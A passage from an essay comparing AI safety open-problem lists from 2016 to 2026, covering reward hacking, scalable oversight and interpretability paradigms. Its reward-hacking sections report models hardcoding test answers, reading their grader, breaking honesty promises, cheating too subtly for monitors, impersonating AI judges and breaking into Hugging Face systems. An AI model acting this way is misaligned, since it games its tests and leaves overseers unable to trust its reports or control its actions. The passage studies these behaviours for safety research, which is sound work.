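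This paper by Ziosi and colleagues and the 2026 Singapore list both call for independent evaluators to have better access to companies' models. According to the Singapore contributors, researchers firmly agree that deeper access permits closer scrutiny. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to provide that access, because evaluators need to see a great deal while companies need to protect their secrets and prevent theft. The two documents are compatible. Researchers agree that access is a problem and have a fair idea of where to look for a solution, but they have not agreed on how much access is enough.

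They disagree more about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The Singapore contributors treated several kinds of research as material for such arguments. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and no safety case can rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. Agreeing on research topics cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what should count as showing that a system is safe.

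*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites Hilbert's list as a precedent. Hilbert was confident that every definite mathematical problem could be settled, but Ziosi and colleagues include difficulties that people may have to manage indefinitely, and even disagreements that may be productive. They also warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to state them clearly. If they are right, a growing list can be a sign of progress.

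The Singapore list also has entries of the third type, which mainly require applying existing methods. Its contributors judged the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to be comparatively mature. They said that the main obstacles were getting companies to adopt common standards and stopping users from removing safeguards, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Such problems belong on a list meant to direct public money, but their presence is poor evidence about the state of the science.

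### Twelve problem families in six lists

Measuring overlap requires grouping differently worded problems into families. The following table does this for six lists: the five problems of 2016, MIRI's second list from the same year, DeepMind's test environments of 2017, the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the two Singapore editions. It leaves out lists limited to a single method and the list by Ziosi and colleagues, whose entries are steps in managing risk.

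"Main" means a list has an entry mainly about the family, whatever the list calls it. "Sub" means the list covers the family within another entry. A dash means the list omits the family or mentions it only as related work.

| Problem family | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | MIRI, 2016 | DeepMind, 2017 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Singapore, 2025 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
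| Reward hacking | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Negative side effects | Main | Main | Main | Sub | Sub | Sub |
| Scalable oversight | Main | Main | – | Sub | Main | Main |
| Safe exploration | Main | – | Main | Sub | – | – |
| Distributional shift | Main | Main | Main | Main | Sub | Sub |
| Deliberate attacks on AI systems | – | – | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Interpretability | – | Sub | – | Sub | Main | Main |
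| Resistance to shutdown or correction | Sub | Main | Main | Sub | Main | Sub |
| Deception and honesty | – | Sub | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Dangerous capabilities and misuse | – | – | – | Sub | Main | Main |
| Interaction among AI systems | – | – | – | – | Main | Main |
| Societal resilience | – | – | – | Main | Main | Main |

The coding is the author's own, and several cells are debatable. One of DeepMind's 2017 environments tests whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. The table counts this under deception, but another coder might call it oversight. The 2021 entry on finding hidden functions in a model counts towards both interpretability and dangerous capabilities, although neither is its main subject. A coder who required an explicit discussion of how an agent explores would mark safe exploration absent in 2021.

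Reward hacking is the only family with a main entry in all six lists. Side effects, distributional shift and resistance to correction also appear in every list, but sometimes only as part of another entry. The families at the bottom of the table became common later, as researchers began to work on systems that talk, help with dangerous tasks and interact with other AI systems.

The table is too coarse to show how much a list can change. The two Singapore editions, a year apart, differ in only one cell, resistance to shutdown or correction. But the second edition dropped whole sections, added others and changed the meaning of some entries it kept.

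### How much of the 2016 list remains

Containment is the share of one list's problems that also appear in another. Unlike a measure that treats both lists alike, it doesn't penalise a later list for being longer. Here is the containment of the five problems of 2016 in each later list:

| Later list | As main entries | As main or sub-entries |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| DeepMind, 2017 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
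| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Singapore, 2025 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Singapore, 2026 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Nearly everything from 2016 still appears in the lists a decade later on the generous count, but containment fell from 80% to 40% on the strict count. Both are reasonable summaries of the same documents, so someone could cite the first to show convergence or the second to show fragmentation.

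The strict figure for 2026 also depends on individual judgements. The Singapore entry on reward hacking has "unintended consequences" in its title, so side effects could count as a main entry too. The section on testing covers unfamiliar situations as well as attacks, so distributional shift could also count. These two changes would raise containment to 4 of 5. On the other hand, the 2016 authors were concerned about the cost of checking a system's work, and the 2026 contributors about supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. A coder who considered these different problems would remove scalable oversight, and that change alone would lower containment to 1 of 5.

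Lists converge only if they contain the same problems in the same sense, so the last change is especially important. But under a reading so strict that any change in the AI systems under study creates a new problem, no problem from 2016 could survive, since language models differ greatly from the simple agents of that time. Yet chemists after Lavoisier continued to study combustion even though they described it in new terms.

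### How much overlap chance would produce

Even a firm count of shared problems would not mean much by itself, because two lists can overlap by chance. Suppose there are 12 problem families. One group picks five at random and another picks eight. Each of the first group's five choices has an 8 in 12 chance of being among the second group's eight, so on average the two lists share

5 × 8 ÷ 12 = 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3 families.

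An observer might be impressed that two groups agreed on three problems out of five, even if both had chosen at random. With 40 problem families to choose from, random lists of five and eight would share only one on average (5 × 8 ÷ 40 = 1).

These are the numbers for the lists of 2016 and 2026, which have five and eight families as main entries and share two. If the 12 families in the table are all there are, two is fewer than expected by chance, though random choices would give two or fewer about 15% of the time. If there are 40 families, two is more than the one expected by chance, though random choices would still give at least two about 26% of the time. Whether the lists look more or less similar than chance therefore depends on the total number of families, which nobody knows, and the result isn't striking in either case.

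The comparison for every later list, counting only main entries, is as follows:

| Later list | Families with a main entry | Shared with the 2016 list | Expected by chance from 12 families | Expected by chance from 40 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepMind, 2017 | 7 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Singapore, 2025 | 9 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
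| Singapore, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

MIRI's list stands out most, because a random choice of five of the 12 families would match at least four of the 2016 problems only about 5% of the time. Similar lists could result from chance or separate discovery, but people who read and talk to one another will also produce them.

The generous count, which includes sub-entries, is even less informative. By that count, each Singapore edition covers 11 of the 12 families, so five families picked at random would have about 4.6 matches on average. The five on the 2016 list have four, because they include safe exploration, the only family missing from the Singapore editions. The 80% overlap mostly reflects the length of the later document.

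The calculation assumes that every family is equally likely to be chosen, which is false. Reward hacking is easy to demonstrate and affects many kinds of AI, so two sensible groups would probably both include it even if they shared no framework. This would raise the overlap expected without a paradigm. The column for 40 families also assumes that the lists cover the same number of families when the families are narrower, but a long document such as the Singapore list would probably cover more. If it covered 25 of the 40, the expected overlap would be 5 × 25 ÷ 40, or about 3.1, almost as high as with 12 families.

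The way the families were chosen is also a problem. All 12 came from the lists, and five are the problems of 2016. The table therefore omits problems that a group could have named but none did. This makes the pool too small and the expected overlap too high, so the table may understate the real agreement.

A fairer test would define the families of problems before anyone looked at the lists, and include some that most researchers consider unimportant. Two people would code each list separately, without knowing who wrote it, and report how often they disagreed. They would also record how each entry describes the systems it concerns and what would count as a solution. Agreement on a narrow question with a stated test, such as how much retraining a protected model should withstand, would then be much stronger evidence than another shared heading.

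## What became of the five problems of 2016

None of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed has a solution that other groups accept as final. Many researchers now run experiments on reward hacking. Researchers still use the term "scalable oversight", but now for a harder problem. Side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift seldom get their own headings any more, each for a different reason.

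### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A favourite early example of reward hacking was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and earned more points by going in circles than by finishing the race. Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases had general causes, and described six:

- The system earns reward for what its sensors show, whatever the true state of the world.
- Complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit.
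- An abstract goal needs a learned model to judge whether the system has met it, and learned models can be fooled.
- A measure that usually goes with success stops doing so under pressure. A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain.
- Some rewards feed on themselves, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- Some physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough system could tamper with it.

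Several of these problems now appear in language models. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely hardcode the answers a test expects, train on the test data and play down problems in their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 searched for the program that graded them and read it.

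The term still means what it meant in 2016, but researchers have added a second one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as taking actions that the designers did not intend but that lead to high reward. In reward-seeking, by contrast, a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other:

| | Reward-seeking | No reward-seeking |
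|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model could hardcode the answers to a test, and concludes that this would score well | The boat program, which has no concept of a reward |
| No reward hacking | The model could hardcode the answers, but expects a grader to notice and does the task properly | The model does the task properly without considering its score |

The new problem is a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked. Meinke warns that such a model will misbehave once it predicts that the graders are absent or easy to fool. He cites an incident in which AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded them for doing this, but that they broke in while pursuing a high score.

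### A test for reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so Højmark and colleagues created situations in which the grader rewards something else. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world where OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. They did not state the preferences in the instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

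Let R₁ be the share of solutions in a given style when the grader prefers that style and users do not, and R₂ the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂)).

A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The measure uses logarithms because the percentage for a style that is already very common or very rare has little room to change.

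The documents set two preferences against each other because an earlier version of the test had failed. When the documents described only one authority's wishes, models trained to please somebody else also adopted those wishes. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must endorse European law. On short programming tasks, the revised test correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please.

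Højmark and colleagues then tested saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among other authorities changed much less. In another test, a model had promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap between the two kinds of training grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

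These tests cover a narrow range of tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. The companies' finished models also go through safety training that these versions lacked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result during a training course and did not find the effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers trained it differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking. This attempt is also the kind of independent check that Navaie could not find in ten alignment papers.

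Researchers have no common test for reward hacking. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used impossible variants of programming tasks, which a model can pass only by exploiting the tests, and reported violation rates below 2% for all 22 models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR in which a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. The two results involve different models and tasks, so they don't show whether cheating has increased.

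### Why training might spread it

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They write that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject, and hope measurements will give people common ground for testing those arguments.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. In training, success is how strongly the algorithm reinforces an attempt.

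Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and training reinforces those attempts 20% more than the others. The share after one round is

0.10 × 1.2 ÷ (0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90) ≈ 11.8%.

After 20 such rounds, the share is about 81%. If no attempts include the reasoning at the start, the share stays at zero, however useful the reasoning would be. The simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* followed this pattern. A trait spread if it was correlated with the quality that earned reward, even though the reward did not depend on the trait, and it could not spread if no available action displayed it.

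Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that exploits one game is reinforced only in that game, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if training was varied enough.

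If this is right, it complicates the usual remedy for a system that has learned the wrong lesson from its training, which is to add more varied examples. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker can do well on all of them, so adding them may not remove the reward-seeking and, the theory suggests, could even strengthen it.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Developers can also penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. But monitors miss some cheating, and training then rewards it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models trained against an AI judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. A monitor that is useful early in training can therefore stop detecting cheating later.

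Hu and colleagues try to confine what the model learns from cheating, rather than penalise it. When their monitor flags an attempt, they update only a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so evading it earns the model no extra reward. Deleting the parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed.

Hu and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple monitors. The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), covers reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also reports a similar effect when a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a stronger model's transcripts, some of which contained cheating. The method narrows the problem under controlled conditions, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the largest models.

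Amodei and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty in 2016. They suggested setting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a system if it exploited them, but warned that a capable system might recognize the traps. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that identified a stated grader preference as a trap and acted accordingly.

### Scalable oversight

In 2016, the problem of scalable oversight was a shortage of feedback. Amodei and colleagues were most interested in a learner that can request its reward when seeing it would be most useful. Such a learner might master an Atari game from a few true rewards by learning that the on-screen score usually matches them. They also suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions wherever the true reward was missing.

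Chatbot developers now do much the same when they train a model on a sample of human judgements and use it to score other answers. This greatly reduces the number of human judgements they need, but the chatbot can also learn to exploit the predicted scores.

The newer problem is that people may be unable to judge the work however much time they spend on it. Developers therefore increasingly use AI auditors to look for bad behaviour in new models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors on models with deliberately hidden behaviours. Their first two ways of rewarding an auditor failed because it learned to hack the reward, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

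Rosu and Wang got better results with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and they included some models with no planted behaviours to discourage false alarms. After this training, an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. But Rosu and Wang knew what a good auditor should find because they had planted the behaviours themselves, and a developer examining a new model would not know this.

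The lack of an answer key also separates scalable oversight from problems that researchers can work on more routinely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and they gave scalable oversight as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

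One benchmark does include scalable oversight by name. Tong and colleagues test it with GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, on the theory that these draw out wrong but plausible reasoning that people would struggle to detect. They report violation rates between 74% and 79% for 14 of the 21 models with a result. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. If a violation simply means a wrong answer, most of these models did about as well as chance, which is hard to believe of models this capable. The scores may reflect how the test was run more than what the models can do. In any case, a science exam measures whether a model knows the answer and doesn't test whether a supervisor can tell when it doesn't.

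### Side effects

For several years after 2016, researchers worked on side effects much as Amodei and colleagues had hoped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gave them a small test environment, and other researchers built larger ones. One influential proposal, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised, for example, because the vase can never be whole again. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) both cite this work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as an incomplete guide to what the designer wants, could avoid side effects "to some degree".

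Language models then changed the problem. The designers of a cleaning robot could not list everything it should leave alone. A language model probably needs no such list, because its training text shows that people dislike broken vases, but it may not act on that information. Tong and colleagues kept the term "negative side effects" and defined it as unauthorised access, excessive use of resources, breaches of privacy and irreversible changes to a computer system. They traced their agent-safety categories to DeepMind's earlier research, which documents that an old problem was carried over to new systems. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.6% to 50%.

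Limiting an agent's permissions addresses only part of the 2016 problem of side effects, since an agent that is allowed to edit a database can still damage records that have nothing to do with its task. Security engineers also had the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs, decades before anyone wrote a list of AI safety problems. Amodei and colleagues proposed something similar, discouraging a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water, but the resemblance doesn't show that one idea came from the other.

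### Safe exploration

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without making a disastrous error along the way. By 2020 it had been studied enough that *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* could cite both surveys of the subject and a benchmark for it. It has largely disappeared from general lists of safety problems, though nothing suggests that it was solved. A more likely reason is that language models get much of their practice on text and in isolated software environments, where a mistake usually does no real damage.

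The term "safe exploration" survives in *ForesightSafety Bench*, in a category called "safe interruptibility and safe exploration". Tong and colleagues found no standard test of these for agents on long tasks, so they built one. It measures whether a model obeys when a person tells it to stop. Violation rates ranged from nearly zero to 100%, so the test distinguishes between models. But it leaves out the 2016 problem, because a robot that obeys every order to stop could still put a wet mop in an electrical socket before anyone could intervene.

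Meinke attributes the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI models did damage outside the task they were given, to reward-seeking. If that is right, the break-in resulted from what the models had already learned, and so differs from unsafe exploration, which concerns the risks of learning.

### Distributional shift

Of the three, distributional shift has changed least in meaning. Systems still fail when conditions differ from those in training, and people who build ordinary machine-learning systems worry about these failures as much as safety researchers do. That may be why distributional shift stands out so little as a safety problem. There is no general test for it, because a system can meet new conditions in endless ways. *ForesightSafety Bench* tests it together with deliberate attacks, using photographs that contain misleading text.

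Safety researchers have become more interested in which goal a system carries into new conditions. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level but learned to run to the right instead. In a new level it could still run well, but it ran towards the wrong thing. Researchers have begun trying to predict such failures from how an agent was trained. One study used more than 100 training procedures and tested each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

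Models that recognise tests sometimes hinder this work, but evaluation awareness is a different problem from distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues worried about a robot that fails to notice it has moved from an office to a factory. A model that behaves well only in tests is a problem because it does notice the difference. Evaluation awareness is closer to what they discuss about trip wires, in their treatment of reward hacking.

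### Did research follow the lists?

A count published in July 2026 gives some idea of what researchers worked on. For the count, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | Per 1,000 papers accepted |
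|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 61 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 83 |

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). The other 11 topics have 267 papers between them.

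Scalable oversight is the only one of the five 2016 problems with its own category, which accounts for 7% of the safety papers. The lack of categories for the other four doesn't show that people stopped working on them. Each paper could have only one topic, so studies of reward hacking were probably filed under alignment training or monitoring. There was also a separate class for reliability, which may include many papers on distributional shift.

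The timing gives little evidence that the lists directed research. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but Hendrycks and colleagues described it in 2021 as already heavily researched. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, two years before the first Singapore list gave interpretability a main entry. Model organisms had a whole section in that list, yet the compilers found only five papers on them over eight years. But recent lists have had little time to influence conference papers, and much safety work appears only in preprints and blog posts, which the compilers did not count.

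Most of the growth has also come from people with no visible link to organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the compilers tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check did, or about 16%. The compilers estimate that they missed around a tenth of such links, far too few to explain the change. Many of the newcomers may never have read an open-problem list.

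### Puzzles or new problems under old names

Over the whole decade, work on the five problems looks more like a series of reformulations than puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, in which the answers found in 2018 should have been starting points for the work of 2026. Researchers kept the old names, but each new kind of AI system did more than earlier results to determine what they worked on. The idea of predicting a reward from limited human feedback did carry over. The penalties for side effects that researchers tested on simulated agents seem to have had much less influence on how people now restrict AI agents, and the current test named after safe exploration measures something else.

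Work on reward hacking looks more like normal science within a single generation of technology. Between July and December 2026, researchers published a way to measure reward-seeking, an outsider tried it on another model, and people from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a joint framework for explaining how traits like reward-seeking spread. According to a note published with the framework, the broader judgements about its role in reducing AI risk were the Apollo authors' alone, so contributors could share a method without agreeing on how much it matters.

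These studies all depend on developers continuing to train models by reinforcement learning against automatic graders. If developers switch to another method, the measurements of o3 may seem as dated as the experiments with vases. The mathematics of how traits spread is more likely to still apply, because it requires only that training reinforce some behaviour more than others.

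## Interpretability as a test case

Mechanistic interpretability was not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but in the July 2026 count it was the largest safety topic at the leading machine-learning conferences. Its researchers have their own problem lists and software. It is also the kind of specialty in which Kuhn would have looked for a paradigm, and its researchers openly argue about whether they have one.

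### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in earlier layers and from weights learned in training. Researchers can read every activation and weight, but they have to work out what the numbers mean.

Suppose that one layer of an image model has only two neurons, and that later layers need to know about three things: cat faces, dog faces and cars. The network could use these patterns:

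| The picture shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat face | 1 | 0 |
| A dog face | 0 | 1 |
| A car | 1 | 1 |

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. A network might represent a car by activating two neurons together. Neurons in the previous layer that respond to wheels and windscreens might have positive weights to both of these neurons, so that a picture with wheels and a windscreen activates the pair. Features joined by weights in this way make up a circuit.

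Neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars, so no single label fits it. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Cammarata (2026) writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous real example responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this on a large scale, representing more features than they have neurons. This works only if few features occur together. A cat next to a dog, for example, would produce the same pattern as a car, (1, 1), so the network would mistake the pair for a car.

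A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features again. Its units, called latents, outnumber those in the layer being studied, and in this case there are three latents. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations from its latents, with a penalty on their total activity. If each latent stands for a direction of length 1, the pattern (1, 1) could come from the car latent alone at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), or from the cat and dog latents at a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. The autoencoder uses the car latent because the penalty is lower.

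The penalty also has an unwanted effect. If the right strength for a latent is *a*, the autoencoder chooses the strength *s* that minimises

(*a* − *s*)² + λ*s*,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at *s* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the car latent comes out at 1.31 instead of 1.41. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several groups have worked on removing it.

### Two problem lists

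In 2022 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability". The title suggests a large number of separate problems that are definite enough for someone to start on, which is what one would expect from a field with a framework.

Nanda also co-wrote a very different list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has 29 authors. Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a funder, and noted that the result did not necessarily reflect what any one of them thought. The paper's three main parts cover methods and foundations, applications, and social questions such as how technical progress could help policymakers.

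The part on methods mostly follows the steps of reverse engineering, which would also apply to an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, they need a better hypothesis or a different way to divide the network. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with concept-based work, in which researchers start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

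Interpretability researchers had a reason for not relying on human concepts. A small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only after taking the network apart. This is probably the closest thing interpretability has to an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, though the task was tiny compared with what language models do.

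Sharkey and colleagues took the three steps for granted but doubted that anyone could yet do the first one properly. They wrote that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers, and that current ways of decomposing them lack solid theoretical foundations. If they are right, researchers studying what the parts do may be studying the wrong parts. Sharkey and colleagues were therefore asking for solutions within a framework while also questioning its first step.

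Its definition of success is also broad. Under this definition, researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. One group could therefore try to predict what a network does on any input, while another tried only to build a better lie detector, and both could say they were working towards understanding. Within two years, this difference in aims had become the main disagreement in the field.

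### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey, the first author of the 2025 list, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that interpretability has always had a paradigm, because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Connectionism studies intelligence through networks of simple units.

On his account, researchers took over the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that several can lie on top of one another. The methods are also similar. Looking for the images that most excite an artificial neuron resembles how Hubel and Wiesel showed in 1959 what particular brain cells were specialised for, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling part of a brain. The standards carried over too. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021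 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey described smaller paradigms that he called waves. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. At the start, some people in machine learning doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so just finding and documenting some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had known of similar cells since perhaps 1998.

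The second wave began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers studied superposition in very small networks. Sparse autoencoders soon followed, and researchers turned from studying neurons to studying latents. For a time, their work looked much like normal science. Shrinkage was a well-defined puzzle, and different groups could measure whether they had reduced it. Sharkey cites four papers from 2024 that dealt with this and similar faults.

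By mid-2025 he thought that a second crisis had begun. DeepMind researchers had published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and several conceptual anomalies remained. Sharkey suggested that an approach called parameter decomposition might resolve them. It divides a network's weights, θ, instead of its activations:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Each component should do one job, such as storing the fact that the sky is blue. A researcher should be able to remove that component without changing the output on any input that does not involve the colour of the sky. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple.

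| Anomaly | Why it is a problem | What parameter decomposition might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature | Researchers cannot say exactly what they are looking for | A feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism |
| Some features take up several dimensions | Nobody can say in general where one such feature stops and the next begins | The limits of the mechanism set the limits of the feature |
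| Features lie in regular geometric arrangements | The theory of superposition does not explain the arrangements | Later mechanisms act on those regions, and this shapes the arrangement |
| A small set of latents misses features, and a large set splits them | No size gives the right list of features | The components have to add up to the original weights, which limits how far anyone can split them |
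| Some representations extend over several layers | The partial solutions are inconsistent with one another | One component can extend over several layers |

For example, an autoencoder with more latents might split the car latent into one for taxis and one for vans. A general latent can also stay inactive whenever a more specific one is active, because training penalizes one active latent less than two. Both faults suggest that a decomposition can have little total activity without being correct.

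Sharkey did not claim the third wave had arrived. He called parameter decomposition an early idea that could not yet handle large networks. His own team works on it, so he has an interest in its success. He also described his argument as partly subjective. Someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for acceptance, could validly call it pre-paradigmatic.

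A crisis does little to support his view, because Kuhn thought that research in a crisis resembles research before any paradigm. The work on shrinkage is better evidence, since a field cannot have normal science without agreed puzzles. But this agreement lasted only about three years, and some of the researchers involved later concluded that they had been measuring the wrong thing.

### What the critics said

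Adam Shai, who has compared alignment with experimental neuroscience, agreed that researchers lack the right framework for studying brains. He saw some weak evidence of this in AI. Experiments are easier to run on language models than on brains, and after several years of them, people can judge how far the inherited ideas have got.

Shai also doubted that parameter decomposition was fundamentally new. With only a few changes, he turned part of Sharkey's essay into an argument for an imaginary paradigm called "activation decomposition", which was roughly what people were already doing. Sharkey replied that he had not called his approach a new paradigm, and that something designed to fix the second wave would naturally resemble it.

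Another reader questioned the assumption that separate mechanisms rarely need the same weights. A network might use one weight at full strength for two unrelated jobs. If this is common, the only faithful decomposition could be a single component containing the whole network, which would bring the researcher no closer to understanding it. Experiments on larger networks may show how common this is.

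Others disputed where the field's ideas came from. A reader with a background in neuroscience pointed out that many of the inherited ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience and AI were less separate, and that almost every science disables parts of a system to see what happens. A sharper critic asked why Sharkey had left out research on explainable AI, an older field that had already discussed many of the same difficulties. If that critic is right, part of the crisis came from interpretability researchers not reading that earlier work.

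The rest of the discussion was about terminology. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, asked what people should say instead of "pre-paradigmatic" when they mean that a field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Daniel Tan suggested saying that interpretability lacks good paradigms, as he had in an earlier post. Benson-Tilsen agreed with that statement but wanted an adjective, so that people could discuss how to do research in any field with the same problem.

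Shai asked Sharkey what a researcher should do differently depending on who was right, and Sharkey wasn't sure it made much difference. It could matter more to a funder. If Tan is right, shared concepts and methods are no reason to expect steady progress, because researchers can share a bad framework.

### A new dispute about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the evidence that had started the second wave. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination of neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

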